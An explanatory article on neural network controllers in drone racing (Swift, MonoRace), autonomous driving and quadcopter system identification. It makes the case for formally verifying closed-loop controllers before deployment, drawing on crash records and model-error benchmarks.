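# Neural network controllers in drone racing, autonomous driving and system identification, and the case for verifying them before deployment

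## What a learned controller is and what it means to verify one

A learned controller is a neural network that maps measurements of a machine, or an estimate of the machine's state, to commands for its motors, steering or brakes. Learned controllers fly racing drones and steer cars. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) dates the first work on neural networks in control to the 1960s. Formal verification means proving by computation that a mathematical model of the machine and its controller meets a precise requirement for every state and disturbance in a stated set. Some researchers in control and computer science argue that learned controllers need this kind of proof before anyone relies on them.

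### The control loop

Control engineers call the machine the plant. Its state is the list of numbers that, together with the command, determines what it does next: for a drone, roughly its position, velocity, attitude and rotation rates; for a car on a flat road, its position, heading and speed. At regular intervals the controller receives the state and returns a command, such as a set of motor thrusts or a steering angle. In symbols,

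x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) = π(x(t)),

where x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the command, f is the plant and π is the controller, which the machine learning literature calls a policy. Putting the second equation into the first gives x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), a single rule with no free command left in it. This is the closed loop, and Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, take it as the object to verify. Each command changes the state that the controller receives next, so an error at one step becomes part of the input at the following step. Feedback of this sort lets a plant resist gusts and worn parts. It can also produce oscillation or runaway in a plant that would have stayed calm if left alone.

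A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero.

A closed loop small enough to work out by hand is

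x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −0.5·ReLU(x(t)) + 0.5·ReLU(−x(t)).

A cart is x metres from a mark on the floor, with x positive to the right and negative to the left, and it moves u metres in each step. The controller that sets u is a network with two ReLU units. The second unit outputs zero when x is positive, the first outputs zero when x is negative, and in both cases u = −0.5x. Every step therefore halves the distance to the mark.

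### Where a network enters the loop

A network can do three jobs in a control system. It can be the controller π itself. It can be a perception network that estimates the state, converting camera pixels into the position and speed the controller needs. Or it can stand in for f, as a model that predicts how the drone or car will move under a given command. Everett lists all three among current uses of networks in control.

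Some driving systems merge control and state estimation. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts two designs. In "mediated perception", separate components identify lanes, signs and pedestrians and build a representation of the surroundings. In "behavior reflex" designs, one network trained on recordings of a human driver maps camera images directly to driving actions. A reflex network need not explicitly estimate the car's position in the lane, so it is harder to tell what the network got wrong when the car drifts.

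Modelling the plant from data is system identification, a field that got its name in the late 1950s. Pillonetto, Aravkin and colleagues (2023), in *Deep networks for system identification*, break the work into three decisions: a family of models with adjustable parameters θ, a method for fitting θ to recorded inputs and outputs, and a validation procedure that accepts or rejects the fitted model. The standard fit minimises

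V(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖y(t) − ŷ(t|θ)‖²,

the average squared gap between the measured output y(t) and the model's prediction ŷ(t|θ) over N recorded steps. A sufficiently flexible model can bring V down to zero by reproducing the noise in the recording, so a low V on the fitting data is weak evidence and engineers test the model on fresh data.

A network that does system identification does not issue commands. Its errors still matter because engineers train controllers in simulators that contain such models, and because every proof about a closed loop applies to a particular f.

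### Two ways of training

Imitation learning starts from a recording of the states an expert, human or automatic, encountered and the commands the expert gave. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average error between its commands and the expert's over the recorded states. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) distinguishes this training error from the execution error, which is the extra cost that results when the network operates the plant instead of the expert.

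Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The designer writes a reward, a number for each step (progress along a race course, say, less a penalty for a crash), and training runs the closed loop over and over, usually in a simulator, adjusting the weights to raise the expected total

E[ r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … ],

where r(t) is the reward at step t and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The expectation runs over the starting states and random events that training generates.

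Either way, the objective is an average over training situations, so a rare disaster barely changes it. If a crash carries a penalty of 1,000 points and happens in one run out of 100,000, it lowers the expected reward by 0.01 points. The designer can raise the penalty, but a state that never came up in training still has no effect on the average.

When a network imitates an expert, a small mistake takes the plant slightly off the expert's path, into states that the recording covers less well, where the next mistake may be larger. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that these errors can grow very large even in plants that look benign. They constructed problems in which the plant damps out disturbances both on its own and under the expert's control, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator has an execution error exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than the error achievable on the expert's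 data. The proof relies mainly on the learner not knowing f. Two different plants are consistent with the demonstrations, each with its own expert, and neither expert would stabilise the other's plant. A network that copies the demonstrations well therefore destabilises one of the two. In a simulation of such a plant, sending no commands at all eventually did better than every imitator they trained.

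This is a worst case. The paper also shows that plain behaviour cloning avoids the blow-up if the expert's trajectories spread widely enough over the surrounding states. In its simulations, networks that output a sequence of commands at once also reduced the blow-up. Even so, a low training error does not by itself imply a low execution error.

### Specifications, tests and proofs

Verifying a controller requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the closed loop must always or never do. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of the specification. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses reach-avoid specifications, which suit vehicles. Each one fixes a set of initial states, a set of possible disturbances, a goal set, an avoid set and a number of steps T. The closed loop satisfies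 it if every trajectory from the initial set enters the goal set within T steps and none enters the avoid set during those steps. For example, a specification could require the cart, starting anywhere within 1 metre of the mark, to get within 0.1 metres of it within four steps and never stray more than 2 metres away.

Safety is the "avoid" part, which requires that the state never enter a set the specification marks as bad. A resting point, such as a hover or the centre of a lane, is stable if states that start near it stay near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Neither safety nor stability implies the other. For example, a drone that hits the ground before settling into a hover is stable but unsafe. If it instead circles forever without hitting anything, it is safe even though it never settles.

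Testing means running the closed loop, in a simulator or in reality, from chosen starting states and checking each run against the specification. Testing that searches for failures is called falsification, and a starting state or input that produces a failure is a counterexample. A cart released at x = 1 passes through 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to 0.0625, so it meets the specification from x = 1.

One line of algebra formally verifies the same requirement. The command is −0.5x for every x, so the next state is always 0.5x. A cart that starts at most 1 metre away therefore gets closer at every step and is at most 0.0625 metres away after four steps. This proof covers infinitely many starting states without testing any of them. Networks with thousands of units cannot be reduced to one line of algebra, so verification programs instead compute bounds that hold over whole regions of states.

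A verification method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false of the model. A program that always returned "unknown" would therefore be sound but useless. Real tools sometimes return "unknown" too; α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". The reason is usually over-approximation. The reachable set, meaning all the states the closed loop can be in at a given time, is generally too hard to compute exactly, so the program computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set does not overlap the avoid set, neither does the reachable set. If it does overlap, the overlap may contain only states that the plant can never reach, so the result is inconclusive. Soundness is also relative to the model, so if f describes the car badly, a property proved of the model may be false of the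 real car.

### Why a fact about the network is not enough

Everett points out that much of the work on verifying neural networks treats the network in isolation. A typical result is a bound on the network's output over some region of inputs. Such a bound is easy to find for the cart's controller, whose command lies between −0.5 and 0.5 whenever x lies between −1 and 1.

A bound on the network's output does not show whether the cart will stop or run away. Suppose the cart's motor is five times as strong, so the plant becomes x(t+1) = x(t) + 5u(t), and the network is unchanged. The bound still holds because it doesn't depend on the plant. But the closed loop is now x(t+1) = x(t) − 2.5x(t) = −1.5x(t), and a cart that starts at 1 goes to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375, moving further from the mark each time. If we instead keep the original plant and swap the two signs in the network, the output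 has the same bounds over the same region, but the distance to the mark grows by half at every step.

The same gap appears in ACAS Xu, a standard test problem. ACAS Xu is a system, under development, that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a large table. Researchers then compressed an early prototype's table by a factor of about 1,000 into 45 neural networks. Most studies of these networks checked properties of a single output, such as whether the network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether the aircraft miss each other. They made assumptions that favor the system, namely perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each turn command instantly and exactly, and an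 intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

The method rounds the state to a grid before the network receives it, so there are finitely many inputs to check. It then works backwards from the collision states to see whether any path leads there from outside the system's operating range. It usually found one within a minute. Replaying such cases in the original system, without rounding, also produced collisions (strictly, separations below 500 feet). In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. A network that responds correctly to an intruder straight ahead can still be part of a control loop that makes this error.

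### The argument for verification before deployment

With these terms the case for verification can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. People use learned controllers, or intend to, in machines whose failures kill, injure or destroy property.
2. Good average performance, in training or in evaluation, places no bound on what the closed loop does in a state that nobody has tested.
3. Testing cannot, in any feasible amount, reach the confidence that such uses require.
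4. A proof can cover a whole set of states and disturbances at once, under stated assumptions about the plant, the sensors and the computer.
5. Developers should therefore check learned controllers formally before deploying them.

Li and colleagues state the third premise most directly, writing that safety-critical use "requires guarantees that cannot be obtained through empirical testing alone". Akinwande and colleagues say much the same about sampling. Industry uses it widely because it scales to large systems, but it cannot provide a formal guarantee, however many samples show no failure.

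Bak and Tran's study provides numbers for the second and third premises. Alongside their backward search, they ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch produced about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million runs, so a tester who ran a single batch would most likely have seen none. The system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in those collisions, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. The simulations drew starting conditions uniformly from the whole operating range, so these rates are not estimates of risk in real traffic.

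The same study has an example of the fourth premise. When Bak and Tran restricted the system's own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved that the loop was free of collisions by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof makes the same ideal assumptions about sensors and manoeuvres, and it applies to the version that rounds its inputs. Bak and Tran state that the original is not necessarily safe just because the rounded version is.

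The conclusion requires proof only of stated properties, which is much less than proof that a whole vehicle is correct. Xiang and colleagues see an urgent need for formal reasoning about driving systems, but they call it "unrealistic" to think anyone will ever verify every part of an autonomous system, and they expect more from architectures that monitor the system while it runs. The conclusion also depends on two claims that are not among the four premises: that proof is feasible for the controllers people actually want to deploy, with their cameras and large networks, and that the assumptions behind a proof hold closely enough in the real machine to make the proof worth the effort.

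## Races and flight tests: what drone racing shows about learned controllers

The case for verifying learned controllers before deployment depends on two assumptions, that they perform well enough for people to want them in real machines and that good average performance can hide failures. Drone racing provides physical evidence on both. Racing quadcopters fly through square gates in a fixed order, fast enough that a small error ends in a collision. Human competitors steer by radio while wearing a headset that shows live video from the drone's camera.

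For years autonomous drones were much slower than human pilots. In December 2019, a drone from MAVLab, a group at Delft University of Technology, beat the other autonomous entries at a championship in Austin, Texas. It then raced a professional pilot, Gabriel Kocher, and finished the course in 11 seconds, while he took six (Fortune, 2019).

### Swift

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots. The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport, according to the University of Zurich. A professional pilot designed the track, which had seven gates and a 75-metre lap in a space of 30 by 30 by 8 metres. The first drone to complete three laps won. Swift had the same weight, shape and propulsion as the pilots' drones, and the pilots had a week to practise.

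Swift's tracking camera combines images with measured accelerations and rotation rates to estimate the drone's motion 100 times a second. At racing speed this estimate drifts because motion blur wipes out the visual features that the camera tracks. A neural network therefore detects the corners of the gates in each image, and the system uses a map of the track to calculate the drone's position from them. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines a prediction with a new measurement according to the uncertainty of each, then uses this position to correct the drift.

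The controller is a second network, with two layers of 128 units. Its input is 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's estimated position, velocity and attitude, 12 for the positions of the next gate's four corners relative to the drone, and 4 for the previous command. It outputs a total thrust and a rotation rate about each of three axes, the same quantities a human pilot commands. Conventional flight-control software turns these commands into motor signals.

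Kaufmann and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator, for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The reward at each step was

r(t) = λ₁·[d(t−1) − d(t)] + r_perc(t) + r_cmd(t) − r_crash(t),

where d(t) is the distance to the centre of the next gate and λ₁ sets the weight of progress. The term r_perc rewards keeping the next gate in the camera's view, and r_cmd discourages violent commands. A crash costs 5 points and ends the episode. An episode has 1,500 steps, so a controller that flies faster collects more progress. The team then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds, compared its behaviour with the simulator's, and trained for another 20 million steps in a simulator corrected for the differences.

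Swift won 15 of its 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also flew the fastest race, by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. It therefore lost almost a third of its races to collisions. A human with a clear lead can slow down, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that Swift has no information about its opponent and flies for the fastest expected time whether it is ahead or behind.

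The same study used simulation to test how such controllers cope with changed conditions. It compared Swift with three alternatives: a learned controller trained in a simplified simulator, another trained there with randomised physics and sensor noise, and a conventional controller that follows a precomputed fastest path. All four completed the track when the aerodynamics were simple and the state estimate was exact. With realistic aerodynamics or a realistically noisy estimate, Swift still completed the track, but none of the alternatives completed a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that Swift had an advantage, because only its training used real flight data. When they gave every method the same model of the noise, the alternatives improved, but only Swift finished reliably. I would not read this as evidence that neural networks are unusually fragile, because the conventional controller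 failed too.

The real system showed two weaknesses. Swift's perception depends on the track looking as it did during training, so a change in lighting can make the whole system fail. Swift also cannot recover from a crash, because every simulated training episode ended at the collision and the controller was never trained on what follows one. Human pilots can hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still flies.

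### MonoRace and the Abu Dhabi competition

Swift raced in conditions that its own developers controlled, as MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First* stresses. In Abu Dhabi in 2025, the organisers, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League, supplied the drones and set the track. They allowed one camera and one inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, and banned external tracking. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes MAVLab's winning system. It was released as a preprint in January 2026 and published in *Science Robotics* that October.

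The competition took place on 11 and 12 April 2025. MRS's *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a rival team's page, gives the same dates. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* wrongly dates the win to November. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* makes a more consequential error by reporting that the drone flew without a preloaded map. MonoRace relies on a map of the gates, and MRS lists track maps among the materials teams received in advance.

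The track had 11 gates in a hall of 100 by 30 metres, and each gate had an opening 1.5 metres wide. A run was two laps. MonoRace's camera takes 90 images a second. The software crops each image to the region where it predicts the next gates will be, and a network marks the pixels that belong to a gate. A line detector then finds the gate's edges and computes where they cross, which locates the corners even when the marked area is ragged. The software calculates the drone's position from the corners and the map, and a Kalman filter combines this position with the inertial measurements.

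The control network has three layers of 64 units, or about 10,000 weights. It receives the drone's rotation rates, motor speeds, and estimated position, velocity and attitude relative to the next gate, along with the location of the gate after that. It runs on the drone's small flight-control chip and sends commands to the four motors 500 times a second, with no conventional controller in between. A network this small, with physical quantities as inputs, is much easier to analyze formally than one that takes in images.

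MAVLab had first trained such networks to imitate mathematically optimal solutions. These flew perfectly in simulation and crashed the real drone, as team member Robin Ferede told ESA (2025), the European Space Agency, whose researchers originated this type of network. The team switched to reinforcement learning. The main term of the new reward was

λ_prog · min( d(t−1) − d(t), v_max·Δt ),

where d(t) is again the distance to the next gate and Δt is the length of a step. The cap v_max removes any extra reward for progress above a chosen speed. Passing a gate earned a bonus. The team subtracted points for fast rotation, for crossing a gate off centre and for turning the camera more than 60 degrees away from the next gate, and a crash cost 10 points. One penalty came from experience: an early network switched the motors between minimum and maximum so violently that they overheated, and the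 team began to penalise abrupt changes in the commands.

The simulator also had a built-in safety margin. It treated the drone as a point and shrank the gate openings to between 0.40 and 0.55 metres, so a drone that just cleared the simulated gate would cross the real one with its centre about half a metre from the frame.

The team relied on domain randomisation to get from the simulator to the real drone. Bahnam and colleagues first fitted the simulator's parameters, such as the thrust and drag coefficients, to flight data. At the start of each training episode they then replaced each fitted value k with

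k·(1 + δ), where δ is drawn at random between −p and p.

For their most cautious network, the team varied most parameters by up to 50 per cent in either direction, so one episode might simulate a drone with half the nominal drag and the next a drone with almost 1.5 times the nominal drag. The network does not receive these values, so the same weights have to work for every drone. For the fastest network, the team narrowed the range for the thrust coefficient to 15 per cent. With randomisation, training averages performance over a wider range of situations, but rare failures still barely lower that average.

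On the fastest lap of the competition, the measured forces and motor speeds at times differed from the nominal model by more than 30 per cent, and the drone still finished. Bahnam and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but the lap is a favourable example, because the same network failed to finish its other three recorded flights. Kaufmann and colleagues had poor results with domain randomisation in their own simulations, but they used a different track, drone and randomisation ranges, so the two studies do not settle how far the technique can be trusted.

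### Simulated and real success

The team trained six control networks during the competition and named each after its fastest time on the real track, in whole seconds. Bahnam and colleagues ran each network 100 times in a simulator that varied every parameter by up to 30 per cent, and also report how each performed on the real track.

| Network | Simulated runs completed | Real flights completed | Mean simulated time | Mean real time |
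| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M16 | 94 of 100 | 1 of 4 | 17.60 s | 16.56 s |
| M17 | 86 of 100 | 5 of 7 | 18.00 s | 17.28 s |
| M18 | 86 of 100 | 8 of 12 | 20.11 s | 18.76 s |
| M19 | 100 of 100 | 5 of 7 | 20.17 s | 19.56 s |
| M22 | 98 of 100 | 7 of 9 | 22.16 s | 22.03 s |
| M23 | 100 of 100 | 38 of 43 | 23.79 s | 23.69 s |

The simulator predicted speed well, with every mean real time within about 7 per cent of the simulated one. It predicted crashes badly, as Bahnam and colleagues note. Across all six networks, 94 per cent of simulated runs succeeded, compared with 78 per cent of real flights (64 of 82). M16 did better than M17 in simulation but worse in reality. Their explanation is that the simulator does not accurately model errors in the camera-based state estimate, and that these errors caused some of the real crashes.

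Four real flights are far too few to establish a success rate. The flights also include hardware faults and software still under development, which account for most of M23's failures. The table therefore describes how complete drones performed, which is what matters for the safety of people below, but it does not isolate the quality of the control networks.

Most of the crashes analysed in the preprint began with bad sensor readings. M16 and related controllers could accelerate the drone at up to 7 g, and the added vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit. Its readings then became erratic, the Kalman filter's estimate diverged from the drone's true state, and the drone flew into a gate. This caused both of M17's crashes. The team then added a check that compares the measured acceleration with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone. If the two differ by more than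 22 m/s², the filter uses the prediction. M17 finished two of four flights before the change and all three after it.

The camera also caused problems. Its long cables bent under acceleration and picked up interference from other components, which corrupted 8 to 75 per cent of the images on ten recorded flights. One drone completed both laps with half its images corrupted, because the software rejected gate corners that did not fit its predictions. Two flights ended in crashes. The camera failed completely on one, and on the other the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and got through one gate before it hit the next.

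The remaining crash happened in a race between four autonomous drones. MonoRace cannot detect other drones, and it flew into a slower one while lapping it. UAS Vision's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World's Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race* lists TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, as the winner of that event.

These failures could have happened even if the control network computed a good command for every state it received. In the accelerometer crashes, the error was in the Kalman filter, which contains no neural network. Even a correct proof that the network flies safely whenever its state estimate is accurate would not have kept the drone from hitting the gate. To rule out these crashes, a proof would also have to cover the estimator and the sensors.

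### The contest with the human pilots

MAVLab's drone raced three former world champions in a knockout tournament. M17 won the quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and M16 won the semi-final in 16.59 seconds, according to the organisers' timing. The human opponent did not record a time in either heat.

The results for the final show no time for either side. M16's only completed flight was the semi-final against Killian Rousseau, so by the team's own count it did not finish the final. Bahnam and colleagues report a win without giving the rule that decided it. In Swift's races, if both drones crashed, the one that had got farther won. A similar rule would explain the result in Abu Dhabi, but that is a guess. Ferede told ESA that the drone "crossed the finish line first", which does not fit the flight record.

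The full bracket is less one-sided than the headline. Autonomous drones recorded a time in two of their six starts, and human pilots in six of their ten. But the two autonomous times were by far the fastest. The best human time was 19.14 seconds. The team beat the champions with networks it knew were less reliable than M23, which had the best record of finishing but averaged more than four seconds slower than the best human time.

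The team also changed the network during the event. Ferede told ESA that they fine-tuned it between runs, and M16 was a retrained version of M17. A proof about M17 would have applied only to M17's weights, so someone would have had to repeat it for M16 before the next heat.

A human, Minchan Kim, won the following season, in January 2026. He beat TII Racing's drone five races to four after it struck a gate in the deciding race and could not continue, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), which carries the organisers' press release. TII Racing had the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds, ahead of MAVLab's 12.832. MAVLab won the main multi-drone race.

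The losing team's difficulties resemble Swift's. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, quotes Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher at the team's institute, who said that Kim could recover from a fall but the drone could not. She added that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and that a nearby drone can disturb the sensors until control is lost. Dajani also describes a race between four autonomous drones in which two clipped gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course and the fourth finished cleanly. A few months earlier, *On Your Own* (2025), a paper on TII Racing's system, had claimed that the system could fly at a professional level without external tracking and was resilient to several lighting conditions. Both accounts can be true, because a system that is resilient to the lighting its team has tried may not be resilient to the lighting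 at a new venue.

### Flying directly from images

Swift and MonoRace both compute an explicit state estimate and pass it to the controller. Other researchers are trying to skip that step. In *Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2024) presented what they believed was the first quadcopter to fly through a sequence of gates without an explicit state estimate. It was slow by racing standards, with accelerations of about 2 g, and some of the computation took place off the drone. Several later systems flew real drones but fed the controller computer-generated images, which a motion-capture system matched to the drone's true position.

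*SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) got much closer to racing performance, with speeds of up to 21 metres per second and accelerations of up to 6 g, using only onboard computation. One network reduces each camera image to a mask that marks the gates. The controller receives the mask, the rotation rates and the motor speeds, and commands the motors directly. It does not use an accelerometer, which saturates on this type of drone, so it avoids the fault that brought down M17.

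SkyDreamer trains its controller inside a "world model", a network that learns to predict what the drone will observe next. During training, the simulator also supplies the true position, speed, camera angle and motor limits, and the world model learns to reconstruct them from its internal memory. Engineers can read the reconstructed values during flight, including the estimated maximum motor speed, which falls as the battery drains. The drone adjusts its path as this limit falls. Access to these values makes the system easier to inspect than earlier image-based controllers, but the reconstructed position comes from a learned model, with no bound on its error.

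Training of this kind has become quick. *Crazyflow* (2026) introduces a drone simulator and describes an experiment with a real drone. Researchers built a visual replica of a room from images and trained a controller in it to steer a small drone towards chosen points. Reconstruction and training together took less than an hour and a half. The real drone reached ten goals in a row, though a workstation did the computing and sent commands by radio. Ten successes at moderate difficulty are weak evidence of reliability, but a team that can produce a new controller in an afternoon will find it hard to justify spending weeks verifying it.

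### From the track to places with people

These results show that a small network, trained mostly or wholly in simulation, can fly a real drone faster than some of the best human pilots, and in Abu Dhabi it did so on equipment that its developers had not chosen. But they are poor evidence about safety. MAVLab trained its networks for one track, and its main event was a 15-minute time trial in which only the fastest run counted. A team that crashed repeatedly but finished one very fast run would beat a team that finished every run slowly. A high crash rate can be a sensible choice under those rules, so it would be unfair to treat M16's record as the best that the method can do.

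The developers have uses beyond racing in mind. The University of Zurich suggests rescue drones that fly into burning buildings, and drones that film action scenes. MAVLab proposes delivering blood samples and defibrillators and searching for people after natural disasters, and expects the methods to carry over to self-driving cars. Kaufmann and colleagues mention ground vehicles, aircraft and personal robots. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge military applications but hope the main ones will be civilian. In most of these settings a crash could injure people, whereas in a race it usually just destroys a drone.

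MAVLab argues that developers can train the same kind of network for safety or energy use instead of speed. The comparison between M16 and M23 gives this some support, because M23 was trained more cautiously and completed far more flights. But M23 still failed in 5 of 43 flights, and its 38 completed flights total only 15 minutes of timed flying. Flying more slowly would also not prepare MonoRace to bring a defibrillator to a crowded street, where a drone would need to detect people and keep clear of them. MonoRace's simulator contains gates, the ground and the edges of the hall, its vision network detects only gates, and it has no requirement to keep clear of people.

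## Measured model error: neural networks in system identification

Swift and MonoRace learned to fly in simulators, and a proof about either controller would also depend on a model of the drone. Researchers can measure such a model's error by comparing predicted motion with recorded motion. The error varies greatly with how far ahead the model predicts.

### Four ways to build the model

Kumpati Narendra and Kannan Parthasarathy proposed neural networks for both the identification and the control of nonlinear plants in a widely cited paper of 1990. Pillonetto and colleagues survey the designs in use since then. The most direct one predicts the next output from recent outputs and inputs:

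ŷ(t+1) = g(y(t), …, y(t−n), u(t), …, u(t−m)),

where g is the network and n and m set how far back it looks. This design needs no measurement of the plant's internal state.

A state-space model keeps a state of its own and updates it at every step:

x̂(t+1) = f(x̂(t), u(t)), ŷ(t) = h(x̂(t)),

with networks in place of f and h. A common version is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries a list of numbers from one step to the next. Training determines what those numbers represent, and they need not correspond to any physical quantity.

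In a neural ordinary differential equation, the network gives the state's rate of change, dz/dt = g(z), and a numerical solver computes the motion. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) dates this design to 2018. According to *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026), such a model can predict over time steps of any size and can learn without measured rates of change, which are noisy.

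The last design adds a learned correction to a physical model:

x(t+1) = f_phys(x(t), u(t)) + g(x(t), u(t)).

For a quadcopter, f_phys contains gravity, the equations of rigid-body motion and a formula in which each propeller's thrust is proportional to the square of its speed. The correction g, called a residual, only has to learn what these leave out, such as air drag or motor lag. In states the recording does not cover, g may be badly wrong, but f_phys still gets gravity right.

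All four designs depend on what the recording contains. Pillonetto and colleagues point out that system identification has long studied how to design the experiment that produces the data, whereas deep learning often starts with an existing dataset. They also discuss the unexpected finding that some large networks fit the recording almost perfectly, including its noise, and still predict fresh data well. However, fresh data from the same kind of flight does not test how well the model predicts other kinds of flight.

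### One step ahead and half a second ahead

Engineers usually fit a model by minimising its one-step error. *A Hybrid PEM-GP Framework for Uncertainty-Aware System Identification of Quadcopters* (2026) uses the classical version as its baseline, in which the model predicts each measurement from all the earlier ones. Its errors never build up because it receives a real measurement at every step. A simulator computes each state from its own previous prediction, so its errors can build up. *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories* criticises single-step training because it does not guarantee stable or accurate predictions over many steps.

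In *NanoBench*, Ullah and Baca (2026) measured both kinds of error on a real drone, a Crazyflie 2.1 that weighed 41 grams with its equipment. They recorded 172 flights totaling 107 minutes. Each model received the drone's true state at one moment and the motor commands that followed, and predicted the drone's state over the next 50 steps of 10 milliseconds each. The learned models were trained on flights that shook the drone at many frequencies, and all models were tested on other flights along circles, figure eights and similar paths. The table gives the mean position error.

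| Model | After 0.01 s | After 0.1 s | After 0.5 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume nothing changes | 5.7 mm | 58.5 mm | 287 mm |
| Physics only | 0.3 mm | 26.5 mm | 636 mm |
| Network only | 4.5 mm | 44.5 mm | 228 mm |
| Physics plus network | 3.6 mm | 12.1 mm | 262 mm |
| LSTM | 5.8 mm | 33.2 mm | 256 mm |

The physics model was the best by far after one step and the worst by far after 50, when it did worse than assuming that the drone had not moved. Ullah and Baca blame small errors in the modelled thrust, which compound over time, but their figures suggest that the modelled force was wrong by about half the drone's weight. The mean velocity error grew steadily from 0.051 metres per second after one step to 2.57 after 50, as it would if the model's acceleration were wrong by a constant 5.1 m/s². That would displace the drone by ½ × 5.1 × 0.5² = 0.64 metres in half a second, almost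 exactly the figure in the table. The error had little effect on the one-step position because 10 milliseconds is too short for a wrong acceleration to move the drone far.

Busetto, Cereda and colleagues (2025) used a better physics model in *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark*. They flew a similar drone with brushless motors, measured the speed of each propeller and fitted the thrust formula to accelerometer readings. They tested the models on a looping path that was not in the training data. Averaged over the half second, the position error was 4.6 cm for physics alone and 4.7 cm for physics plus a network, so the learned correction did not reduce the position error. The network alone averaged 8.1 cm and the LSTM 11.9 cm. In NanoBench, where the physics model was poor, the same kind of correction reduced the average error from 22 cm to 9 cm.

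Rotation was harder to predict. The standard torque formula missed a slow component of the drone's real torque, and Busetto and colleagues got better results by assuming that the rotation rate never changed. Adding a network to that assumption reduced the error in rotation rate by less than 1 per cent, and the two models without physics did worse than the assumption. In NanoBench, the LSTM's predicted rotation rate was wrong by 5.2 radians per second after half a second, while assuming no change gave an error of 0.45. A quadcopter accelerates in the direction its body points, so an error in attitude soon becomes an error in position.

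### Corrections learned from flight

Swift's simulator used a physical model with learned corrections, none of them neural networks. Kaufmann and colleagues modelled the aerodynamic forces with polynomials in the drone's velocity and motor speeds, fitted to flights on the race track. They chose polynomials over a network because training needs a fast simulator. They then flew the first version of the controller for three runs while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position, and measured two sets of errors.

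For the dynamics, the team compared measured accelerations with simulated ones at 800 to 1,000 points. During retraining, the simulator corrected the acceleration using the errors at the five recorded points most similar to the current state and thrust command. For perception, the team compared the onboard estimates of position, velocity and attitude with the true values and fitted nine Gaussian processes, one for each component. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that yields a range of plausible curves through the data instead of a single curve. The team used different methods because the dynamics errors were largely repeatable, whereas the perception errors varied randomly. Retraining therefore used randomly drawn versions of the perception errors.

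A correction of this kind is based on the old controller's flights, but the retrained controller flies differently. Kaufmann and colleagues checked whether this mattered by flying the retrained controller, measuring its errors and retraining again. In simulation, the second round changed the distance from the gate centres by 9 cm on average and the lap time by 0.02 seconds, so one round was enough on that track. The nearest-neighbour correction would still give no warning in an unfamiliar state, because it always uses the five nearest points, however far away they are.

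Other researchers use networks for the same purpose. NeuroBEM adds a learned correction to an aerodynamic model of a larger quadcopter. Busetto and colleagues note that the NeuroBEM data came from aggressive flights in a motion-capture hall of 25 by 25 by 8 metres. Ullah and Baca cite Neural-Fly as an adaptive controller that learned from minutes of flight data and coped with strong wind.

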